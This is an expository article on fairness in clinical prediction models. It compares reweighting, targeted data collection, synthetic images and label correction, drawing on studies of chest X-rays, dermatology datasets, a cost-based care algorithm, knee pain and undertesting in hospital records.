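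As groups are divided more finely, they soon become too small for weighting to help. In the Stanford X-rays, 5.4% of patients are Black, 41% are women and 16% are over 80. If these attributes were independent, about 780 of the 222,792 images would come from Black women over 80. Balancing all 24 combinations of race, sex and age would give each of these images a weight of about 12. Only about 29 of them would be labelled "no finding". Balancing every combination of group and label would give each of those 29 a weight of 160, and a network could easily memorise so few images.

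One possible compromise is to train most of the model on all patients and use balanced data only for the final part. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) does this to predict deaths in hospital, retraining the final part of the network on data balanced across combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. Far fewer parameters then depend on the heavily weighted patients, but the smallest combinations still contain as few people as before.

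## The case for collecting more data from the group served worst

Weighting can give a small group's patients more influence on the model, but it adds no patients and reduces every other group's influence. Collecting data from more patients in the small group makes its predictions more stable and leaves the other groups' data intact. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that in fields like medicine, developers should make models fairer by investing in data rather than by giving up accuracy.

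Face recognition offers a precedent. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, note that after researchers published commercial systems' error rates for different groups, companies collected more data on the people their systems served worst. Overall accuracy often rose as well.

### Learning curves for each group

To estimate how much new patients would help, Chen and colleagues fit a learning curve for each group. If $n_g$ is the number of training patients from group $g$, the group's expected error is roughly

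$$\text{error}_g = \alpha_g\, n_g^{-\beta_g} + \delta_g.$$

The first term shrinks as the sample grows, and $\beta_g$ determines how fast. The constant $\delta_g$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, made up of noise and any bias inherent to the type of model.

A developer can estimate the curve before recruiting anyone, by training the model on random subsets of the existing data and testing each version on held-out patients. Suppose the average error for a group is 0.200 with 100 of its patients, 0.150 with 400 and 0.125 with 1,600. The first fourfold increase lowered the error by 0.050 and the second by 0.025, half as much, so $\beta$ is 0.5 (because $4^{0.5} = 2$). Solving for the other two values gives $\alpha = 1$ and $\delta = 0.10$. The curve predicts an error of 0.1125 with 6,400 patients, and no number of patients would bring it below 0.10.

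The first term usually dominates at practical sample sizes, which makes $\delta$ hard to estimate. The gap between two groups also need not shrink steadily. Chen and colleagues showed that two groups' error curves can cross twice, so the group with the higher error can change and then change back as both samples grow.

On the census data, the gap between men's and women's false negative rates (the share of high earners the model missed) fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000. The gap was about 0.06 with all the training data, and extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data of the same kind gave about 0.04. The gap in false positive rates was about 0.08 in both cases, so more data would not have narrowed it.

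In the intensive-care study, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict deaths from the frequencies of 10,000 common words in the notes from the first 48 hours of a stay. It reached an AUROC of 0.81. They then trained it on larger and larger subsets, repeating the process 50 times and always holding out at least a fifth of the patients. As the training set grew, error fell in all five ethnic groups and some of the gaps between groups narrowed. Curves relating error to training-set size fitted the results well.

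This experiment supports collecting more data in general, but it supports targeted collection less strongly because the subsets grew in all groups at once. The smallest groups also provided little data. A fifth of the 583 Asian patients, for example, is about 117 people, of whom about 17 died. For cancer patients, the researchers estimated that a larger sample would not help and recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

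The researchers enlarged one group alone in only one test, which predicted readers' ratings from the text of book reviews. Reviews of books by women made up 18% of the data and had a mean squared error of 0.358, compared with 0.224 for books by men. The researchers fixed the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and increased the number for women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for women's books fell well below the error for men's. But the researchers had discarded most of the reviews of men's books, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a developer added reviews of women's books to the full dataset.

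### Patients from the group and patients from elsewhere

Chen and colleagues' curve for a group includes only that group's own patients, although a model trained on everyone also learns from the rest. Rolf and colleagues added a term for the whole training set, of size $n$:

$$\text{error}_g = \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g.$$

The first term covers what the model can learn only from the group's own data, and the second covers what it can learn from any patient's data. Suppose blood pressure raises the risk of stroke equally in every group, but each group has its own baseline risk. The model can then use data from all patients to estimate the effect of blood pressure, but it needs data from the group to estimate that group's baseline.

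The table shows the formula for a group with 1,000 of 10,000 training patients, with $\sigma^2 = \tau^2 = 1$, $p = q = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.10$.

| | Group's own term | Shared term | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.0316 | 0.0100 | 0.142 |
| 1,000 more patients from the group | 0.0224 | 0.0095 | 0.132 |
| 1,000 more patients from elsewhere | 0.0316 | 0.0095 | 0.141 |
| Unlimited patients from elsewhere | 0.0316 | 0 | 0.132 |

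With these values, adding 1,000 patients from the group lowers its error about as much as adding an unlimited number from elsewhere. Those 1,000 patients also slightly lower the error for other patients, because the shared term falls for everyone. A second 1,000 from the group would help it less, lowering its error only from 0.132 to 0.127.

Often a developer can afford only a fixed number of patients and has to decide how to divide them. Let $\pi_g$ be a group's share of the patients the model will serve. If $p$ and $q$ are the same for all groups, the share of the training data that minimises the average error over all patients is

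$$s_g = \frac{(\pi_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h (\pi_h \sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and equal $\sigma^2$, a group that makes up 10% of patients should supply about 19% of the training data. In a training set of 10,000, raising the group's share from 10% to 19% lowers its error by about 0.009 and raises the large group's error by less than 0.001. Average error across patients falls slightly, so over-representing a small group can make sense even to a developer who cares only about overall accuracy.

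The formula has limits. Rolf and colleagues found that the exponents differed between groups in real data. They also found that adding patients from some sources can make predictions worse for other patients, which the formula does not allow for.

### Weights compared with better proportions

In the earlier example, there were 9,000 patients from group A and 1,000 from group B, and giving the groups equal total weight made the average loss only as precise as an unweighted average over about 3,600 patients. If the developer had recruited 5,000 patients from each group, the average would have needed no weights and would have had the full precision of 10,000 patients.

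Rolf and colleagues proved a general version of this, in which the most efficient weights are inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the loss in each group. For any other weights, a different combination of weights and group sizes gives the same expected average with less variance. For example, if losses in group B have twice the standard deviation of those in group A, the best way to estimate the plain average of the two groups' losses is to recruit two patients from B for each one from A, and give each patient from B half the weight of a patient from A.

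The proof concerns how precisely a sample measures a given model's loss. It does not guarantee that training on a better-divided sample produces a more accurate model. Rolf and colleagues tested that on five datasets: everyday images, skin lesions, book reviews, online-course records and census data. They kept the size of each training set fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. They compared ERM with training that weighted the groups to match their shares of the population and, for the two image datasets, with Group DRO.

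The skin-lesion data had 11,952 images, which the model classified as benign or malignant. The two groups were patients aged 55 and over, who supplied 43% of the images, and younger patients. When the model was trained on 4,092 images, overall AUROC fell sharply once older patients supplied less than a fifth of them. Group DRO improved the groups' results more than weighting did in both image datasets. Both methods helped most when one group was almost absent, and helped less as the proportions approached those that gave the best results. Weighting made little difference to predictions from the census and course records, and made predictions of book ratings worse.

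Rolf and colleagues concluded that reweighting partly compensates for poorly chosen proportions but raises accuracy less than starting with good ones.

Their fitted curves also show roughly how much more data further progress would take. For older patients, the shortfall from a perfect AUROC depended almost entirely on the number of images from older patients, with a power-law exponent of 0.20. Doubling that number would cut the shortfall by about 13%, and halving the shortfall would take 32 times as many images. But performance for younger patients also improved with images from older ones. The researchers warn against relying on the exact values, because quite different parameters can fit the same results.

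They also tested whether a small pilot sample could guide later collection. Using 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, they fitted the curves and chose the proportions that should minimise the higher of the two errors. On average, these proportions worked better than equal ones or the genres' natural ones. But when the new sample was eight times the size of the pilot, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot.

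### Women and men in chest X-ray data

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) ran the clearest medical experiment on training-set proportions, published as *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They used the X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, 43.5% of which came from women, to train networks to recognise 14 diseases. Women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. The researchers kept the number of training images constant and matched the number of cases of each disease between the sexes, so differences in disease frequency could not explain the results. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data.

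Networks trained only on men had a lower AUROC for women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. Even when one sex supplied a quarter of the images, its average AUROC was significantly lower than with a balanced set. The pattern held for three types of network and in the Stanford X-rays.

Larrazabal and colleagues found no significant difference, for either sex, between training on a balanced set and training only on images of that sex. Half of the images in an all-male training set could therefore be replaced with images of women without measurably harming performance for men, which fits the idea that a network learns many of the same things from both sexes' images. The harm to a sex that made up only 25% of the training set did not come from having very few images, since a quarter of the set was still about 12,000.

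The experiment kept the total number of images fixed, so it measured the effect of replacing men's images with women's, not of adding women's images to an existing dataset. A more balanced dataset may still not produce equal accuracy if some conditions are harder to see in women's X-rays.

### Collecting images of dark skin

Dermatology is a good test of targeted collection because public datasets contain few images of dark skin. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) combined more than 1.1 million public images and found that 5.8% showed skin of types V or VI, the darkest on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. The number of images has grown exponentially, but the amount of new information in them has largely levelled off. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, estimates that AUROC is 0.07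 lower for darker skin.

In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021) describe Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a dataset built for this problem. They searched ten years of records at Stanford's clinics for Black patients who had had a biopsy, since the clinics photograph every lesion before removing it. They matched each lesion on dark skin with one on light skin from a patient of the same sex and similar age, with the same diagnosis where possible. Two dermatologists reviewed every patient's skin type, and all diagnoses came from laboratory examination of the tissue. The first version had 440 images. The final one has 656, of which 207 show dark skin, according to *DDI-CoCo* (2024).

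The dataset is so small because building it took a lot of specialists' time. The researchers first used it to test three existing models for detecting skin cancer. The table shows each model's AUROC for light skin (types I and II) and dark skin (types V and VI).

| Model | All diseases: light | All diseases: dark | Common diseases: light | Common diseases: dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
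| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

At its usual threshold, DeepDerm detected 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. Daneshjou and colleagues retrained it with Group DRO and two other methods meant to make models work across groups, but AUROC for dark skin stayed between 0.45 and 0.50. They concluded that the problem was a lack of diverse training data. However, the test put these methods at a disadvantage because DeepDerm's training images had no skin-type labels, so the researchers had to use the source of each image as a substitute.

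*Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022) reports that additional training on the DDI images closed the performance gap between light and dark skin. If a few hundred well-chosen images are enough, targeted collection can take much less work than assembling the hundreds of thousands of images in X-ray collections. But DDI comes from a single university's clinics and has only about 50 cancers on dark skin, so the size of the benefit elsewhere is uncertain.

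Skin tone may also be the wrong target for data collection. ModelDerm had no gap on common diseases, which suggests that its difficulty was with rare diseases. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) found only a small effect of skin tone on DDI and raises the question of whether differences in disease matter more. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, a model's errors depended on the type of condition, not on demographic factors, and part of the remedy was training data for rarer conditions. The group served worst may therefore be people with a particular disease, and developers should check this before recruiting by skin tone.

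Recruiting new people takes more effort than searching old records. Ward, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*, advertised to American adults who were searching for skin problems on their phones. About 657,000 people saw the advertisements, 90,445 clicked, and 5,749 sent in photographs over 251 days. A trained team removed identifying details, and ten dermatologists provided the diagnoses. The public dataset has 10,408 images from 5,033 contributions.

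Ward and colleagues did not recruit by skin tone, and fewer than 1.5% of contributors had one of the three darkest of the ten tones on the Monk scale. At that rate, finding 1,000 such people would take at least nine years. A larger campaign would be faster, since the advertisements reached fewer than a tenth of the people searching. But Ward and colleagues suggest specifically recruiting people with dark skin or recruiting in more countries. Their dataset is also better suited to rashes and infections than to cancer, since growths of all kinds make up less than 5% of it.

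### Synthetic patients

Generating images is cheaper than recruiting patients. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) used diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images. They trained each model on real images labelled with the diagnosis and, in some versions, with an attribute such as sex. They generated images evenly across subgroups, without changing how common each disease was, and trained a diagnostic model on the real and synthetic images.

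Researchers trained chest X-ray models on Stanford images and tested them on images from the National Institutes of Health. Adding synthetic images to the training data raised average AUROC by 5.2% in relative terms and shrank the gap between the sexes by 44.6%. For skin photographs, they limited the less common sex to 100 training examples. Synthetic images raised the model's sensitivity for three skin cancers by 27.3% among American patients and by 63.5% in an Australian dataset, where the gap between the sexes shrank by a factor of 7.5. Dermatologists diagnosed the synthetic images about as accurately as real ones.

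Some of these gains look large because the comparison was weak. On slides of lymph tissue from a new hospital, synthetic images combined with random colour changes improved accuracy by 48.5% over a plain model, but by only 3.2% over a model trained with the colour changes alone. The skin-image generator had also learned from unlabelled Australian photographs, so part of the improvement on Australian patients may have come from these real photographs.

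An image generator can help a model learn more from the patients already in its training data, which would lower the error at a given $n_g$ on the learning curve without increasing $n_g$. But the generator can't supply signs of disease that appear in none of its own training images. Ktena and colleagues recommend synthetic images only as a complement to collecting real ones, and warn that a poor generator could make existing biases worse.

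*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites findings that image generators can under-represent dark skin and produce skin images that are unreliable for diagnosis. Synthetic data may therefore be least dependable for the groups that most need more data.

Researchers have also generated synthetic health records. HealthGen, the model in *Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations*, generates intensive-care records for patient groups that are scarce in the real data. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* uses a diffusion model to add synthetic data when predicting which patients will return to hospital.

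### Consent, mistrust and the burden on those recruited

Targeted collection places the heaviest burden on the people whom existing models serve worst. Rolf and colleagues warn that it can subject them to undue surveillance or bypass their consent. A developer whose only goal is to reach a target number has a motive to do both.

To get consent, Ward and colleagues told contributors, before they sent anything, that their photographs would be public and that someone might still identify them. An ethics board approved the procedure, and the licence forbids users of the data from trying to identify contributors. When fewer than ten people shared a combination of potentially identifying details, the researchers hid those details or merged the people into a larger group. This protects members of very small groups, but makes it harder to check how well a model works for them.

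Using existing records, as Daneshjou and colleagues did, avoids asking patients for more photographs or visits. But these records include only people who reached a specialist and had a biopsy, so they will include few people from a group with poor access to care.

Mistrust affects the quality of the data as well as the quantity. If people who distrust hospitals or technology companies decline to take part, and their health differs from that of the volunteers, recruiting more volunteers will not make the model accurate for the whole group. In Ward and colleagues' project, about half of contributors gave their age, sex and race. Black, Hispanic and Asian people were under-represented compared with the census, although the comparison is rough because the questions differed. People may have had reasons other than mistrust for not taking part or not answering. Still, a developer should test the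 final model on patients from ordinary care as well as on volunteers.

Learning curves can help limit the burden. If a group's curve is already flat, developers have little reason to ask additional members to give up their time and privacy. Rolf and colleagues add that when a group seems to need far more than its share of the data, developers should ask why. The model may suit the majority better, in which case they should improve it before recruiting more people.

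## The case for checking the labels first

Balanced training and targeted data collection both rely on the recorded label being correct. If the label measures different things in different groups, both remedies can make the model learn the same error more reliably. On this view, developers should find out what the label measures in each group before they reweight patients or recruit new ones.

In an earlier example, doctors missed a third of the cases in group B, so the records showed a risk of 20% instead of 30%. Suppose group A has the same true risk and doctors record every case there. With 9,000 patients from group A and 1,000 from group B, a model that cannot tell the groups apart predicts 29% after ordinary training, which is close to the true 30%. Balanced ERM lowers the prediction to 25%, and so does recruiting another 8,000 patients from group B, so both remedies make the prediction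 less accurate for every patient.

A test against the recorded labels would give the opposite impression. In group B, the squared bias seems to fall from 0.0081 to 0.0025, because the prediction moves from 29% to 25%, closer to the recorded 20%. Measured against the true risk of 30%, the squared bias rises from 0.0001 to 0.0025. A model that could tell the groups apart would predict the recorded 20% for group B whatever the weights.

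There is also some evidence that label bias is the more serious problem in practice. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately corrupted several datasets and concluded that label bias matters more than under-representation and that researchers overemphasise the latter.

### Health costs as a measure of health need

Many American health systems run care management programmes that offer patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because these services are expensive, health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

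*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and included their algorithm scores, insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

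The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race. But the hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, so cost was a proxy label for need.

The researchers' test was to compare how ill Black and white patients were at the same score. If $H$ is a measure of health and $R$ is the score, a score that means the same thing for both groups satisfies

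$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{Black}] = \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{white}].$$

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, more anaemia and higher cholesterol than white patients.

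The same test on costs showed little difference by race. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who checked calibration by race against the label, cost, would have concluded that the algorithm was fair.

The two results are compatible because care for Black patients cost less than care for equally ill white patients, by an average of $1,801 a year at the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, inflexible jobs and mistrust of doctors. An algorithm that predicts these costs more accurately also reproduces the difference more closely.

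The researchers simulated a programme without the gap by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no algorithm could know in advance, so it overstates what a better label could achieve.

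A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained three new models on the same data in the same way, changing only the label. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
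|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Each model predicts its own label best, but also has some ability to predict the others. The racial make-up of the selected group varies much more than predictive performance does, with almost twice as many Black patients under the last label as under the first.

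Doctors' judgement did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Within each band of scores, choosing patients at random would have made the share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Most of the bias therefore came from the label, and they removed it without adding new patients or changing the training method.

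### Pain as a label for knee X-rays

Even labels based on expert judgement can have the same problem as cost, which is an administrative figure that few doctors would mistake for a diagnosis.

Knee osteoarthritis is more painful, on average, for Black patients than for white patients. Radiologists usually grade its severity from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Among patients with the same grade, the racial gap in pain is nearly as large. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the scale may miss damage inside the knee.

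In 2021, a team of American researchers tested these explanations by changing the label. They used data on 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict the pain that patients reported in each knee instead of the radiologists' grade. The network received only the X-ray. The researchers trained it on 25,049 observations of 2,877 patients and tested it on the other 1,295.

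Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on average. Among patients with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. Among patients with the same network score, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network score accounted for 43%. For income, the grade accounted for 16% of the gap in pain and the network score for 32%. For education, the figures were 8% and 30%.

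The network's scores still predicted pain after the researchers adjusted for race and socioeconomic status, and within each group they predicted pain better than the grade did. The network therefore doesn't seem to have simply recognised race from the X-ray and predicted more pain for Black patients. The X-rays seem to contain signs of painful damage that the grade leaves out.

The researchers could not identify these signs, and they did not test the network on patients from another study. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, although the grade explained less, at 10%.

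The choice of label could affect treatment, since patients with higher grades are more likely to receive a knee replacement. In a simulation, the researchers counted a knee as eligible for surgery if it had both severe pain and severe damage. When they measured damage by the network's score instead of the grade, the eligible share of Black patients' knees rose from 11% to 22%. They did not observe how surgeons decide whether to operate.

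Another experiment suggests that more varied data adds to the benefit of better labels. The researchers retrained the network without any Black patients and compared it with networks trained on equally large samples that included them. The network trained without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, while the networks trained with them accounted for 4.9 times as much on average. Training a network to reproduce the grade would not have rewarded it for learning signs that the grade ignores, however many Black patients were in the data.

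### How labels become biased

A poor proxy differs from the quantity of interest by different amounts in different groups. Cost is one example, and hospital readmission as a measure of the quality of care is another. Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that using readmission this way penalises hospitals with many poor or non-white patients.

Labels can carry human bias when they record a doctor's opinion or decision. The Kellgren–Lawrence grade is a mild case, because radiologists may apply it consistently and still miss some of the damage in Black patients' knees. The problem is worse when doctors treat similar patients differently. For example, there is evidence of bias in how doctors assess women for heart disease. A model trained to predict which patients a cardiologist would refer for further tests would learn this bias along with the cardiologist's expertise.

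Errors can also arise when software extracts labels from written reports, as it did for the large chest X-ray collections. Ceccon and colleagues warn that partly automated labelling is especially likely to reinforce biases. This can happen even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. Suppose it misses one in ten mentions of a disease and labels a report "no finding" if it detects no disease. A patient with one disease then has a 10% chance of being labelled "no finding". A patient with three diseases gets that label only if the software misses all three, a 0.1% chance if the errors are independent. A group whose members usually have a single disease, as younger patients might, would therefore have a much larger share of its ill patients labelled healthy.

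### Unequal testing

Labels can be wrong even when every recorded test result is correct. Developers often define a disease by a laboratory result and count patients without a result as healthy. Several definitions of sepsis, for example, depend on a blood culture, so a patient who never had one is labeled negative. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, studied what happens when doctors test some groups less often than others.

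Let $y$ be 1 if the patient has the disease and $t$ be 1 if a doctor orders the test. If the test is perfectly accurate, the recorded label is

$$\tilde{y} = y \times t.$$

Chang and colleagues call a difference in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship". They call a group "undertested" if its members are less likely to get a test than members of another group with the same risk. The table shows an invented example in which sepsis is equally common in two groups but one group is undertested.

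| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 100 |
| Patients with sepsis who had a test | 80 | 50 |
| Recorded frequency of sepsis | 8% | 5% |
| Apparent false alarms from a perfect model | 20 | 50 |

A model that identified all 100 cases in each group would seem to raise far more false alarms in group B, and a developer might respond by making it less sensitive there. A model trained on these labels would underestimate risk in both groups, and more so in group B if it could recognise the group from other features. If the hospital then tested only patients with a predicted risk above 6%, it would test typical patients in group A but not in group B. The next set of records would contain even fewer cases from group B.

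Undertesting one group does not always make a model worse at ranking that group's patients. Chang and colleagues proved this for simplified cases in which the recorded features fully determine who has the disease. If two groups have the same features and risks, a model cannot distinguish between them, so its AUROC is the same in both.

If one group has riskier features, the gap in AUROC between groups depends on which group doctors undertest. In simulations, the gap grew as doctors missed more cases in the high-risk group. When they missed cases in the low-risk group, the gap never exceeded 0.01, even when they missed nearly all of them. The low-risk group had few cases to begin with, so the model could still learn what the disease looked like from the high-risk group.

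A gap can also appear if the disease has different signs in each group, as heart attacks can in women and men. Whether it does depends on which cases doctors miss. If they miss only the mildest cases in each group, a model can still learn to rank patients by risk. But if they look for men's symptoms in women, they may miss severe cases, and the order of risk in the labels is then wrong. Even when the ranking is right, predicted risks can be too low for the undertested group.

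The researchers then compared testing in 337,630 admissions of white patients and 80,293 admissions of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, a widely used collection of records from a Boston hospital. Black patients were significantly less likely to have several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays.

Chang and colleagues note that this does not prove undertesting, since the two groups may have had different illnesses. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) made a closer comparison in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, pairing Black and white adults in emergency departments who had the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score. A difference in testing within these pairs is better evidence of undertesting, although two patients with the same triage score can still differ in risk.

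### Choosing another target or relabelling

The remedy depends on how the label went wrong. If the label is a poor proxy, developers can choose another target, as the manufacturer of the cost algorithm did. This takes little work if the records already contain a better measure, but it requires people who understand the clinical setting well enough to see what each candidate label leaves out.

Expert relabelling is better suited to extraction errors and careless readings. Specialists can re-examine the original image, ideally without seeing the first label or the patient's group. Relabelling a sample from each group shows how often the labels are wrong, and relabelling the training set corrects them. But experts reproduce any bias they share with the original labellers. A second radiologist who applied the Kellgren–Lawrence scale perfectly would still miss anything the scale doesn't measure.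 A more independent standard, such as laboratory examination of tissue or the patient's later outcome, avoids this problem.

Neither approach works well for missed tests. Chang and colleagues point out that the label already refers to the right disease, so changing the target is less helpful. An expert also cannot recover the result of a blood culture that nobody took. Hospitals can test a random sample of patients whom doctors would not normally test, but this costs money and applies only to future patients. For existing records, developers have to estimate which patients had an undiagnosed disease.

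### Modelling missed diagnoses

If 5% of a group's members have a recorded diagnosis, it could be that 5% are ill and doctors find them all, or that 10% are ill and doctors find half. Features and recorded diagnoses alone are not enough to tell which is true. Methods that correct for missed diagnoses therefore need more information, as well as assumptions about how testing works.

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, use the record of who had a test. Their method has four steps.

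1. Train a disease model on tested patients only.
2. Train a second model to estimate $\hat{t}$, the probability that a patient with given features and group membership gets a test.
3. Keep the recorded results of tested patients, and give each untested patient the disease model's current estimate as a provisional label, $q$.
4. Retrain the disease model on everyone, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

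In step 4, the loss for a patient with predicted risk $\hat{y}$ is

$$\ell(q, \hat{y}) + q\,\ell(\tilde{y}, \hat{y}\,\hat{t}),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual loss for predicted probabilities (cross-entropy). The first part keeps the prediction close to the provisional label. In the second, $\hat{y}\,\hat{t}$ is the probability that the patient is ill and also gets a test, which is the only way to get a positive recorded label.

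The second part lowers the prediction for untested patients, and lowers it more when a test was likely. Suppose an untested patient has a provisional label of 0.40. The prediction that minimises this patient's loss is about 0.30 if the probability of a test was 0.9, and about 0.39 if the probability was 0.1. Patients from undertested groups therefore move up in the ranking relative to patients whom doctors test readily.

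Chang and Wiens first tried the method on simulated data, where they knew which patients were ill. In their main example, doctors tested a quarter of patients, and the group with half as much disease was twice as likely to be tested. Counting untested patients as healthy gave a median AUROC of 0.657 across different versions of the disease, compared with 0.787 for the method and 0.815 for training only on tested patients.

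That simple alternative did better in a typical case but was less reliable, with a worst-case AUROC of 0.623, compared with 0.768 for the new method. The new method also had the smallest median gap between the groups' ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold.

They then used the records of 5,301 intensive-care patients to predict sepsis. About 90% of these patients had received a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as true and hid some of them according to invented testing rules. In one setting, where one racial group was 1.5 times as likely as the other to get a test, the method had a median AUROC of 0.620. A model trained on all the diagnoses reached 0.633, and the best competing method reached 0.593. Three competing methods had smaller gaps between the groups, although one ranked patients worse than chance.

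The method therefore produced a model nearly as accurate as one trained on complete labels, but even with complete labels, accuracy was low. The experiment shows only that the method can correct the kind of testing bias the researchers built in. The method assumes that tested and untested patients with the same recorded features have the same risk. If doctors order tests because a patient looks ill in ways the record does not capture, the method will overestimate the risk of untested patients. It also cannot learn about the kinds of patients doctors never test.

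*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses a different clue, the stage of the disease at diagnosis. If a disease only gets worse without treatment, a group whose members are often diagnosed at a late stage probably had many missed early cases.

The method is a hidden Markov model, which describes a process that moves between states that nobody observes directly. Here the states are no disease, early disease and late disease. In each period the disease may progress, and the patient may get a test that reveals the current stage. The chance of a test depends on the stage and, before the late stage, on the patient's group. Suppose patients with early disease have a 10% chance of a test per period in group A and 5% in group B. If their disease did not progress, 41% of these patients in group A and 23%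 in group B would have a diagnosis after five periods.

The researchers find the rates of disease, progression and testing that best fit the records. They then estimate which undiagnosed patients would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested them as often as a closely monitored reference group. They add these estimated diagnoses to the data and train an ordinary prediction model on it. The model can still predict different risks for different groups if the disease itself is more common in one of them.

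In simulations with 50,000 patients, an ordinary model underestimated risk in the undertested group, where 1.34 cases occurred for every case it predicted. Removing group membership from the model's inputs barely helped (1.30), but the new method reduced the ratio to 1.01. The method did less well when the simulations violated its assumptions. When tests missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, the ratio was 1.20. When the disease progressed faster in the undertested group, the ratio was 0.90, so the model overestimated the group's risk.

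Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also applied the method to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 British adults. In any six-month period, people with diabetes had about ten times the odds of a urine test as people without it, and women had about 0.7 times the odds of men. Non-white people and people in the poorest areas had somewhat higher odds than others. A developer who looked only at sex, race and income would have missed the largest difference in testing, which was associated with diabetes, a clinical risk factor.

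Among people without diabetes, an ordinary model predicted too few cases, with a ratio of observed to predicted cases of 1.55. The new method brought the ratio to 1.01, but this is weak evidence that it works, because the "observed" cases included those the method had added. Its other estimates are more informative. It estimated that the disease takes about four years on average to go from early to late and that doctors had diagnosed 58% of cases, both consistent with earlier research. A direct test would require screening a sample of people without a diagnosis.

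### Replacement targets are also proxies

A common objection to changing the label is that the new one will also be a proxy, and may only replace a known bias with an unknown one. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that health has no single, precise measure. A count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, and people with fewer doctor visits receive fewer of them. Reported pain depends on mood and circumstances as well as on the condition of the knee.

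This is a good reason not to treat any label as the truth, but some proxies are still better than others. To compare groups fairly, developers need to know whether patients with the same need receive different labels. They can examine this by comparing several measures that are unlikely to have the same errors. In the cost study, recorded diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results all indicated that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. If Black patients also had more undiagnosed conditions, the true gap was larger than measured. The count of chronic conditions would miss those undiagnosed conditions, so a correction based on it would be too small but still in the right direction.

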